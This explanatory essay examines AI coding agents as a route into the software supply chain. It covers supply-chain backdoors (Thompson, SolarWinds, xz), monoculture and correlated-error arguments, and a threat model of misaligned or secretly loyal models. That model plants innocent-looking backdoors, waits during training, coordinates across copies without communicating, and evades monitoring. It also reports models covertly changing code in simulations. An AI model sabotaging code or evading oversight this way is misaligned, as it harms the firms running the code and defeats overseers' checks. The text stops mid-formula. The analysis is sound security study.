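# AI coding assistants as a channel into the world's software supply chain

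## How code from an AI model reaches running software

AI coding assistants use an AI model to suggest, write or review computer code. Well-known examples include GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The models behind them come mostly from a handful of families. A model family is a set of related models from one developer, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that share training data and methods. There are three views on what it means for security that a few model families produce so much of the world's software. One is that shared models create shared weaknesses, which would make software a monoculture, where many users rely on the same component and one flaw affects them all. Another is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, could gain influence over infrastructure through the code it writes. The third is that the danger is overstated,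 because software already passes through checks that apply to all code, whether or not a human wrote it.

In September 2026, AI agents started over 40% of the proposed changes on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. How much that matters depends partly on what happens to a change after a model writes it.

### One change, from request to release

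Suppose a developer at an insurance company wants to let customers upload documents through the firm's website. She types the request into a coding agent, a coding assistant that edits files, runs commands and submits changes by itself over many steps. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to take an action such as reading a file or running a command. The harness carries out the call (in some set-ups only after the developer approves it), adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as finished. For the upload feature, the agent might search the existing code to find where the site handles forms, write the new code, try to compile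 it, fix the resulting error and run the tests. The developer can watch each step, or she can set the harness to accept every tool call and work on something else.

The agent will probably not write everything itself. Somebody has already published code for receiving files and checking their format as a package on a public registry, from which any program can fetch it. Once the website needs that package to work, the package is a dependency. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) lists agents' ability to install dependencies without asking the user as a benefit, but adds that it can become a risk. Installing the package brings in code that neither the developer nor the model wrote, including the package's own dependencies.

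None of this is unique to AI. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. Some packages are critical, meaning that an unusually large number of other programs depend on them. The paper uses core-js, a JavaScript library with 32 million downloads a week, to show how much can depend on a maintainer staying available.

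When the code works, the agent records the change as a commit and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the project. Many agents add a line to the commit that names them as co-author. Researchers use such signs to count AI-written code, and a commit or pull request with one is called agent-marked. But as Robbes and colleagues note, developers can turn the signs off in the agent's settings, so these counts leave out an unknown amount of AI work.

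The new code then sets off automatic checks. Kumari describes continuous integration, the process that builds and tests each change before a project accepts it, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. The checks can include a scan for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner did not intend. Tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. For example, a test might confirm that a customer can upload a claim form without checking whether a different customer can open it. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have overlooked the same thing in both. Errors are correlated when different models, or a writer and its reviewer, make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

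A human reviews the code next, usually alone. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had handled them. In 78.9% of cases a single developer reviewed, fixed and merged the code, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Groups merged nearly the same share of pull requests as single reviewers did (80.3% against 81.2%). These rates don't establish whether extra reviewers help, because groups mostly handled bug fixes while single reviewers mostly handled new features, and the data don't cover which code broke after it was merged.

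After the merge, a build system turns the source code that programmers read into a form that computers run, and packs it into a release. The publisher often signs the release with a cryptographic key, so that anyone who installs it can check where it came from. The code may go live without any further human decision. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes a process in which every submission triggers a chain of tests, builds and security scans, and "if it passes, it deploys".

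The insurer's customers can now upload their documents. If the firm also publishes its upload code as a package, other companies may install it in their programs and will then be running a model's code, whether or not they use AI themselves. The people, tools, dependencies and build systems along this route make up the software supply chain.

### Why one change upstream reaches so many

A package is upstream of the programs that depend on it, and a compiler is upstream of everything it compiles. Changes to upstream software reach users as updates. Most users install an update without reading it, because earlier updates from the same source were fine and reading every one would take too long. Security specialists were worried about this practice decades before AI models could write useful code.

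Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes how a compiler can add a backdoor to a program without leaving any sign of it in the source code. Thompson altered the C compiler, which translates C source code into runnable form, so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, the result would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added a second one. The C compiler is itself written in C, and the second alteration made it recognise its own source and put both alterations back in. He could then compile this version once, install it as the official compiler and delete the alterations from the source. Every later compiler built with it would still contain them, and the login program would keep accepting his password "with no trace in source anywhere".

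Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that no amount of reading source code will protect you. That is somewhat too bleak, since according to a note in an annotated copy of the lecture, a later doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, drew the more usable lesson that important systems should be treated as untrustworthy and have independent limits on what they can do.

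The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, reached its victims through a company's own updates. SolarWinds sold Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office, dates the first intrusion to as early as January 2019 and records that the US government later identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In February 2020 the intruders began to insert a backdoor, a vulnerability added on purpose and meant to stay hidden. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. The malicious file stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, then gathered information about its surroundings, and the intruders chose which victims to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November.

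SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a bad update and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. A US official said nine federal agencies were among the victims. An attacker upstream in the supply chain can thus reach thousands of customers and choose which ones to compromise. GAO adds that the purpose was espionage but that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

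In the xz case of 2024, the attacker was one of the project's own maintainers. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that a single developer had maintained for years, and nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2021 a contributor named Jia Tan, "presumably a pseudonym" according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), began sending improvements. Other accounts, which Przymus and Durieux believe were puppets, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. By December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes alone and publishing releases. Most of the work was useful and dull, and documentation and translations were the most common contributions. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all in 2024.

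Those commits put a backdoor into OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but several Linux distributions had modified it to work with another component that did. The usual signature checks at installation did not catch the backdoor because, as *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out, the release carried a genuine signature from a trusted maintainer. Requiring two of three independent parties to approve each release would have made the attack harder.

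A curious engineer, Andres Freund, stopped the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much computing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a login attempt on his machine took about 0.8 seconds when it should have taken 0.3. At that point the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They call the discovery lucky, which seems right.

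### Four sources of harmful code

The new feature on the insurer's website might let a stranger read customers' documents because the code never checks who is requesting them. That missing check could have any of four origins.

- An accident. The model made a mistake, as human programmers do. Nobody intended it and nobody is hiding it.
- An outside attacker, who does not control the model but gets harmful code in through it. The attacker might publish a hostile package that the agent then installs, compromise the coding tool, or plant instructions in text that the agent reads, a technique that goes by the name of prompt injection.
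- A company or state that controls the model. It could train or instruct the model to weaken certain code for certain users.
- The model's own aims, if the model is misaligned and the flaw serves some end of its own.

Vyskočil and colleagues divide the risks in much the same way, separately listing mistakes, prompt injection, trust in the vendor, and what they call the "evil agent", which acts on bad intentions that no one gave it. Sabotage, in which whoever or whatever writes the software deliberately damages or weakens it, can come from any of the sources except accident.

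Reviewers often cannot tell from the finished code which source is to blame for a flaw. Even after many people had examined the xz project's history, Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether another contributor's patches, which the backdoor relied on, were honest improvements or part of the plan. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More careful training should reduce accidental flaws, but it would not stop a vendor from inserting one deliberately. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines cuts off the vendor's access to its files, but the model still makes the same mistakes. A high rate of careless errors in AI-written code is also not evidence that any model has harmful aims, and a model without such aims can still install a hostile package.

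### One author inside many firms

Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of one project, and the SolarWinds intruders compromised one vendor's product. A popular model, by contrast, is already writing code at many firms that chose to use it, and the insurer's competitors may well be asking the same model for the same upload feature. Robbes and colleagues found that both established organisations and young projects use coding agents, and that a few agents account for most of the adoption.

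In all three historical cases, someone could in principle trace the harm from a compiler, vendor or package to the programs that relied on it. But if an AI model tends to leave out a certain check, the omission can turn up in thousands of programs that share no dependency, and no list of components would connect them. The omission would also be harder to undo. Debian dealt with xz by going back to an earlier version, but there is no earlier version to go back to when thousands of private codebases contain the same mistake, written slightly differently in each.

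A coding agent also has more access than a package author. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that on a developer's own laptop, the agent has the same permissions as the developer, including access to passwords and keys, and that the vendor of a commercial model can read the prompts and files and run commands on the machine. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could also help outside attackers by producing the believable, routine contributions that attackers use to build credibility. Building credibility was the part of the xz operation that took years.

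Of the older cases, Thompson's compiler is the most similar to an AI coding assistant, because it also shaped programs that other people believed they had written. Thompson's flaw left nothing in the source for a reviewer to find, whereas a model's output is source code that people and scanners can read before it is merged. But a compromised compiler is a single object that an investigator can take apart, while a model's output varies with the request, the surrounding code and the model version.

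The phrase "one author" is also imprecise. Two firms that use the same model share its trained parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, but their sessions do not ordinarily share a memory or a plan. Shared parameters can produce the same weaknesses in many places without any coordination. For a misaligned model to gain influence through its code, the same aim would also have to arise in separate sessions, and the code from each would have to serve it.

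## The case that a few shared models mean shared weaknesses

The monoculture argument requires only that many users share the same flaws, not that anyone wants to do harm. Security specialists first made the argument about operating systems. Others later extended it to decision-making algorithms, and then to AI models that write and check code.

### From one operating system to one algorithm

In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this dominance was itself a security problem. They said an attack threatens a whole society either by striking a unique and indispensable target, such as air traffic control, or by cascading from one machine to the next. A government can concentrate its defences around a few unique targets, but cascades are harder to stop. The Nimda and Slammer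 worms spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

A backup server can keep a hospital running after a disk breaks, but if both servers run the same operating system, one worm can take down both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted different systems rather than more copies of one, and proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published their paper had warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case, which is a reason for some caution, but Geer and colleagues wrote that their comments would apply to any company with similar dominance.

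The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why popular products suffer more attacks. Attackers prefer common targets, and an infection spreads easily when the next machine probably runs the same product. The first reason applies better to AI-written code than the second. An attacker who learns that a popular model tends to omit a certain check knows what to look for at thousands of firms. But the code differs from firm to firm, so an attack that works on one would often need changes to work on the next.

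Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, moved the argument from software to decisions. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that this can do harm even in normal times, in addition to the usual worry that a good shared algorithm will fail everywhere when conditions change. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, whereas a human evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by adopting the algorithm, yet both would hire better people on average if neither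 did.

The loss can be small. It is about 4% in one of the original paper's cases, which has three candidates, and zero under one standard model of ranking. A follow-up, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it covers. The older worry about everyone failing together applies to code, but the theorem doesn't transfer well, because it depends on two firms competing for the same candidate, and one insurer's good upload form doesn't use up anything another insurer needs.

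In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring that by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants. If both in fact wrongly refuse the same 5%, the measure is 5.

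They hypothesized that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. When they trained models on the same data rather than on separate samples from the same source, failures generally coincided more. Error rates were almost identical in the two set-ups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The results were mixed for sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. On images, the models built without one had the most coincident failures, the opposite of the prediction, and how developers adapted the foundation model greatly affected how often failures coincided. Two firms that use the same coding model may therefore share fewer flaws than the common source would suggest, depending on how each has set it up.

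Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separates dependence on one component from dependence on one algorithm, and suggests that AI-assisted programming may link the two. He examined 61,565 public submissions to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026. Variable names and data-loading code also became more alike, but Burtch found no convergence in how contestants approached the problem.

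Burtch's explanation is that people still make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, which tends to make those remaining choices the same way each time. This seems relevant to security, because the developer at the insurance company who tells her agent that customers need to upload documents may well say nothing about who can open them, leaving that choice to the model. But Burtch didn't measure vulnerabilities, and contestants have a reason to stand out that most firms lack.

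### A thousand firms and one missing check

Suppose a thousand insurers each need the upload component, and any one component has a 2% chance of lacking the check on who may open a document. The numbers in this example and in the one about review below are illustrative.

If a thousand authors work independently, about 20 insurers end up with the flaw. The count typically strays from its average by about 4 (the standard deviation), so a total above 30 would be rare.

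Suppose instead that one model writes all thousand components and that its flaw is wholly shared. There is then a 2% chance that every component has the flaw and a 98% chance that none does. The average number of flawed components is still 20, but the standard deviation is 140.

If four equally popular model families make mistakes independently, each family writes code for 250 insurers and the standard deviation is 70.

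| Who writes the components | Average number with the flaw | Standard deviation | Chance that 250 or more have it | Chance that 500 or more have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent authors | 20 | 4 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Four independent families | 20 | 70 | about 8% | about 0.2% |
| One shared author | 20 | 140 | 2% | 2% |

Variety makes joint failures smaller but more frequent. Going from one author to four families raises the chance that at least 250 insurers have the flaw at the same time from 2% to about 8%, because any of the four can now cause a failure of that size. The chance that all thousand have it falls from 2% to roughly one in six million.

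Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the size of the failure:

- If every affected insurer adds the same amount of harm, concentration makes no difference, since the average is 20 in each case.
- If harm grows with the square of the number affected, one shared author is nearly four times as bad as four families and about 48 times as bad as independent authors.
- If a failure at 250 firms already overwhelms everyone who could repair it, and further failures add little, four families are worse than one.

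For services that can stand in for each other, such as payment companies or hospitals, harm probably grows faster than the number that fail. Customers of a failed payment company can switch to another, unless the others have failed too.

A flaw will rarely be wholly shared, since the same model writes different code for different requests. But the argument holds even if flaws are only partly shared. Suppose that when one insurer has the flaw, any other has it about 12% of the time instead of 2%, a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the number of insurers with the flaw is then about 44, ten times what it would be with independent authors.

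The first two rows of the table are also idealised. Human programmers learn from the same textbooks and make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Assuming four independent model families is generous too, because the three models compared in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) produced the same classes of vulnerability from identical prompts. The relevant comparison is between the habits human programmers share and the habits models share, and the example doesn't show how large that difference is.

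Critics of the original argument had practical objections to variety. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to monitor. Bradner (2004) accepted that with ten vendors who shared no code, a flaw in one would put only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three. Coding models have the same difficulty if only a handful of families are good enough to use. Even Schneier, who co-wrote the original 2003 report, later argued in *Software Monoculture* (2010) that diversity matters but protecting existing infrastructure matters more.

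### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

The example so far assumes that nobody checks the components before release. If an independent reviewer who misses 30% of flaws checks them, the 2% chance of a flaw falls to 0.6%. But if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and misses 90% of the author's flaws, the chance only falls to 1.8%. Across the thousand insurers, that means an average of 18 with the flaw instead of 6. The firms may not realise how little this reviewer helps, because the same reviewer could do well in a test on flaws from other sources.

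Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this to software that one model family writes, defends and tests. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a certain flaw on a given task, and t the chance that the tester misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the tasks on which the builder goes wrong tend to be the ones on which the tester misses the flaw. In the example, the first term is 0.6% and the covariance adds 1.2 percentage points.

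Some covariance is normal, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that a shared model adds to it. A model that habitually leaves out a check tends to treat code without the check as normal, so it is less likely to flag the omission when it reviews the code. He proposes measuring the effect with a ratio, ρ, the tester's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. Here that is 90% over 30%, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and a ratio below 1 would mean the tester was especially good at catching the builder's mistakes.

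The ratio matters because existing standards define independence by organisation. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, calls for a reviewer who is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem adds that buying the second model from another vendor is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on much of the same public code. He recommends measuring ρ separately for each class of flaw, and again whenever either model changes.

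He also takes the objections seriously. Conventional tools such as static analysers, which check code against fixed rules, don't share a model's blind spots. But they find only the flaws their makers wrote them to find, and Ghanem says they don't check authorisation logic, which includes the insurers' missing check. Human reviewers have blind spots too, but probably different ones, provided they form a view before they read the model's assessment.

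The article reports no new experiment. Ghanem calls the claim that the three roles fail together a hypothesis, and says a ratio indistinguishable from 1 for builders and testers of the same family would refute it. The 90% in the example may be too pessimistic. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), coding agents reviewed vulnerable code they had just written and identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, a miss rate of about 30%. This doesn't give a value for ρ without the same agents' miss rate on flaws in code written by others.

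### Correcting the model once for everyone

Defenders of shared models can reply that a shared model can also be corrected once for everyone. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that improvements to shared assets have brought sweeping benefits in machine learning. If the model's developer halves the flaw rate to 1%, the average number of insurers with the flaw falls from 20 to 10 the next time they all need such a component, and no insurer has to do anything. To get the same result from a thousand human programmers, somebody would have to retrain all of them.

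This is a good reply, and it means that a monoculture could be safer on average but still prone to larger failures. How much correction would offset the concentration again depends on how harm grows with the number affected. If harm grows with the square of that number, a single model family would need a flaw rate of about 0.5% to do as well as four independent families at 2%.

Birman and Schneider (2009) make a related defence of shared systems in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible protection. Automated diversity means varying each copy of a program by machine, for example by arranging its memory differently, so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. This can stop attacks that depend on such details, but it would not add a missing permission check.

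The larger problem with the reply is that correcting the model doesn't fix the components already in the insurers' codebases. Microsoft could write one patch for every copy of the same Windows version. Even so, Geer and colleagues observed that many ordinary users didn't know how to keep up with patches, and that operators of critical infrastructure were reluctant to install them casually because they couldn't risk an outage. The patch that would have stopped Slammer was six months old when the worm struck. The insurers' components all differ, so each insurer would have to find and repair the flaw itself.

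Old code also affects what the corrected model writes, because agents imitate the existing code they read. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the related code was. In one experiment, the agents wrote web applications alongside existing ones, and insecure existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. In another, the agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects at places with a known memory-safety vulnerability, and the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. When asked to explain their vulnerable choices, the agents cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Security warnings reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

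The larger figure comes from only 20 pairs of tasks, at places where programmers had already made a mistake, so it is probably not typical of everyday work. But the C and C++ tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, and every agent did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. A better model is evidently not enough to stop old flaws from producing new ones. Secure neighbouring applications also improved what the agents wrote, so an insurer that repairs its old code should get better new code too.

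AI may make those repairs cheaper. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Automated systems in the final found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Each insurer would still have to run such a search on its own code and install the patches. If the search used the same model family that wrote the upload component, it might also fail to detect that the component lacks the check this family tends to leave out.

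## The case that a misaligned model could gain influence through the code it writes

The misalignment argument starts from the same missing check on the insurers' upload form, but supposes that the model left it out on purpose. For a model to gain influence over infrastructure this way, six things have to be true:

1. The model has an aim its developer did not intend, and the aim holds across many copies.
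2. Those copies work on code that matters.
3. The model can write a flaw that looks like an innocent mistake.
4. The flaw gets past review and testing.
5. The code goes into use and the flaw stays in it.
6. Someone or something can later find the flaw and use it.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, assesses its own models for a version of this chain.

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

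In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) estimated the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In one of the nine pathways it examined, the model puts backdoors into Anthropic's own systems. People would struggle to notice these backdoors, but later AI models would find them fairly easily and could use them to begin other pathways, such as running on Anthropic's computers without monitoring.

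For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, and then rated the factors standing in the way. These are four of the nine:

| Pathway | Misaligned acts needed | Difficulty of the hardest act | Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of such aims | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in code | Few | High | Moderate | Moderate |
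| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Many | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varies | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Many | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

A model would misbehave thousands of times only if it had a consistent aim, and Anthropic found no sign of one. That finding is less reassuring about backdoors, because a few lapses might be enough.

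Two of the pathways reach other organisations, but only AI developers and major governments, not insurers, power companies or open-source projects. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen not to prioritise such third parties, and that it is less able to measure the risks there because customers can connect Claude to whatever they like. The argument about the wider software supply chain therefore takes Anthropic's reasoning further than Anthropic did. Anthropic came somewhat closer to that argument in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, it warned that if AI developers or governments use models heavily to write critical code, the models might insert vulnerabilities and exploit them.

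Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm from outside customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic. According to a summary in the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, this is because outside use is lower in volume and more conservative. That may be true of any one customer, but it looks doubtful for all customers combined, given how many of GitHub's proposed changes now come from agents.

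Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in 2025. In August 2026 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept the rating at low in September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, and said that models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

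The ratings cover only catastrophes, so a low rating is compatible with a fair chance of smaller sabotage. They are also hard to compare with other estimates, since Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability. A developer also has an interest in how its own models score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided a limited outside check on the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

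### Why a model might wait

A model with an unintended aim might behave well for a long time, for reasons set out in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Training adjusts a model's parameters when its behaviour scores badly. If a model understands this and cares about something beyond its current task, it has a reason to behave well in training. Its developers will probably train the aim away or withdraw the model if it acts on that aim openly, but if it behaves as they want, the aim may survive and the model may get more access. This reasoning applies to many different long-term aims. Carlsmith put the probability of models behaving well for this reason at roughly 25%, assuming developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

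Leaving a backdoor would suit a model that is waiting, because a backdoor does nothing visible until somebody uses it.

Sceptics can object that nobody has observed such a model. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4 found no consistent dangerous goals, although Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report that frontier models covertly changed code in simulated scenarios. Carlsmith also suggests that waiting may be a poor way to gain power, and that the extra reasoning scheming takes may hurt a model's performance, in which case training would select against scheming.

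Proponents reply that a misaligned model waiting for an opportunity to act would pass the same behavioural tests as an aligned one. This is true, but it also makes their claim hard to refute. Evidence would have to come from other sources, such as examining the model's internal workings or running tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

### Copies that act alike without communicating

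One misaligned copy of a model at one firm would be like one disloyal programmer, and firms already have some defences against those. The risk would extend to infrastructure only if many copies acted on the same aim, which is why it matters that a few model families write so much code.

Because copies of a model share their parameters, they tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways. Each reply is partly random, but the randomness averages out over many tasks. Suppose a misaligned model would leave a flaw it could use in 1% of the tasks that gave it the opportunity. Then 100,000 opportunities would produce about 1,000 flaws without the copies communicating. Human conspirators have to find and trust each other, and investigators can look for their messages.

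The copies might even be able to build on each other's work without communicating. People can sometimes coordinate by guessing what others will do, and copies of one model should be far better at this, since each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. A later copy might therefore recognise a flaw that an earlier one had left on purpose, and a copy reviewing code might recognise it too and, sharing the aim, approve it.

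Having several model families limits this risk. If each of four families had an independent 5% chance of having such an aim, the chance that at least one had it would be about 19%, compared with 5% if there were only one family. But the affected family would write only part of the world's code, and models from the other families could review it. The chance that all four had such an aim would be 1 in 160,000, and even then their aims might conflict. As with accidental flaws, though, it is optimistic to assume independence.

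One objection is that copies with identical parameters may not behave the same way, since the insurer's copy and a power company's copy have different instructions and work on different code. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Tests should reveal the first kind, and the second should affect few copies because the conditions for it are rare.

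The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that a misaligned model might act on its aim only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it stands to gain a lot. Either condition could be rare in testing and common in real work. So a clean test record puts no firm limit on how many deployed copies would act on such an aim, although it is some evidence that the aim doesn't exist.

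### A loyalty that somebody put there

Someone could also give a model a hidden aim deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. One risk they describe is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person or group. They argue that a chief executive with sole access to AI research and hacking abilities could use them to instil loyalties that others cannot detect. They focus mainly on political and military power, but a coding model with a secret loyalty could also prepare access to banks or power grids. A state might instil such a loyalty by infiltrating or pressuring the model's developer.

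This version strengthens two links in the argument. All copies of the model share an aim because someone designed them that way, and a person who knows what to look for is waiting. But people inside the company would also have to keep the plan secret from colleagues who can inspect the training data and the model.

Anthropic's August report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, one reason is that it would be difficult to train a capable backdoor into a model without detection, and the other is that self-interested people would have little motive to engineer a catastrophe. The second reason is weak, since someone who expects to end up in charge of a country may think the result serves their interests. The first is better, but Anthropic partly weakens it in the Opus 4.6 report, where, as NDTV quotes it, the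 company expected narrow bad behaviours produced by deliberate data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch".

### From an aim to a usable flaw

A misaligned model can do little harm through low-stakes software such as an insurer's upload form. The systems that matter most, such as the software that controls a power grid, change slowly, and their operators may not let coding agents work on them. But those systems also run packages from public registries, so code that a model writes for those packages could still reach them. A model does not choose its assignments, though, and most of the packages it works on will not be critical.

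Anthropic's main evidence against the third link, the skill to write an innocent-looking flaw, is that its models have been clumsy at deception. In 2025 it gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tested whether the model could complete both without a monitor noticing. When allowed to reason in writing before acting, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. It also made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Newer models are much more capable, but in the August 2026 report Anthropic still considers them unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

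Anthropic acknowledged in the pilot report that this evidence is more reassuring about long, complicated plans than about single acts. Leaving out one permission check is a single act, and human programmers often do it by mistake. Putting a flaw where it would give a model real influence is much harder, which is why Anthropic rated the backdoor pathway as highly complex.

Anthropic's argument about the fourth link, passage through checks, makes the number of copies an advantage for the defender. A model that wanted to do harm would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where somebody is monitoring, and the monitoring would probably catch at least one. Anthropic could then restrict or retrain the model. If a model makes 100 attempts and each has a 2% chance of being recognised as deliberate, the chance that all 100 go unrecognised is only about 13%.

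The calculation assumes the chances are independent. Suppose instead there is an 80% chance that the monitoring cannot recognise this kind of sabotage at all, and a 20% chance that it recognises each attempt 10% of the time. The average is still 2% per attempt, but the chance that all 100 go unrecognised is about 80%. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's confidence on similar grounds. He notes that models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

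Sabotage is even harder to recognise outside Anthropic. If the insurer's reviewer spots the missing check, she will probably just fix it, and nobody will learn whether the omission was deliberate. Somebody would have to compare flaws across many firms to see a pattern.

The flaw then has to survive in use. Developers may remove it by chance when they rewrite or update the code. A backdoor may also be useless if a firm restricts what its servers can connect to. Anthropic counts such standard security practices as moderate protection for its own systems. Proponents can answer that operators of critical infrastructure are reluctant to change software that works.

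The sixth link seems the weakest when the aim arises by accident. Anthropic argues in the pilot report that a planted flaw has to be much easier for later models to find than for people. But if later models are far better than people at finding flaws, they will also find the many accidental ones already in ordinary software, and a planted one adds little. The later models would also need a compatible aim, even though their developer will have trained them differently.

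A proponent can fairly reply that a planted flaw is where the planter wants it, while a chance flaw may not be, but this strengthens the case only modestly. The dilemma mostly disappears in the secret-loyalty version, because a person who knows about the flaw can use it long before any model could find it unaided.

### What the links multiply to

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of the links, provided that each one takes the earlier links as given:

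P(chain) = P(aim) × P(access, given the aim) × P(skill, given both) × …

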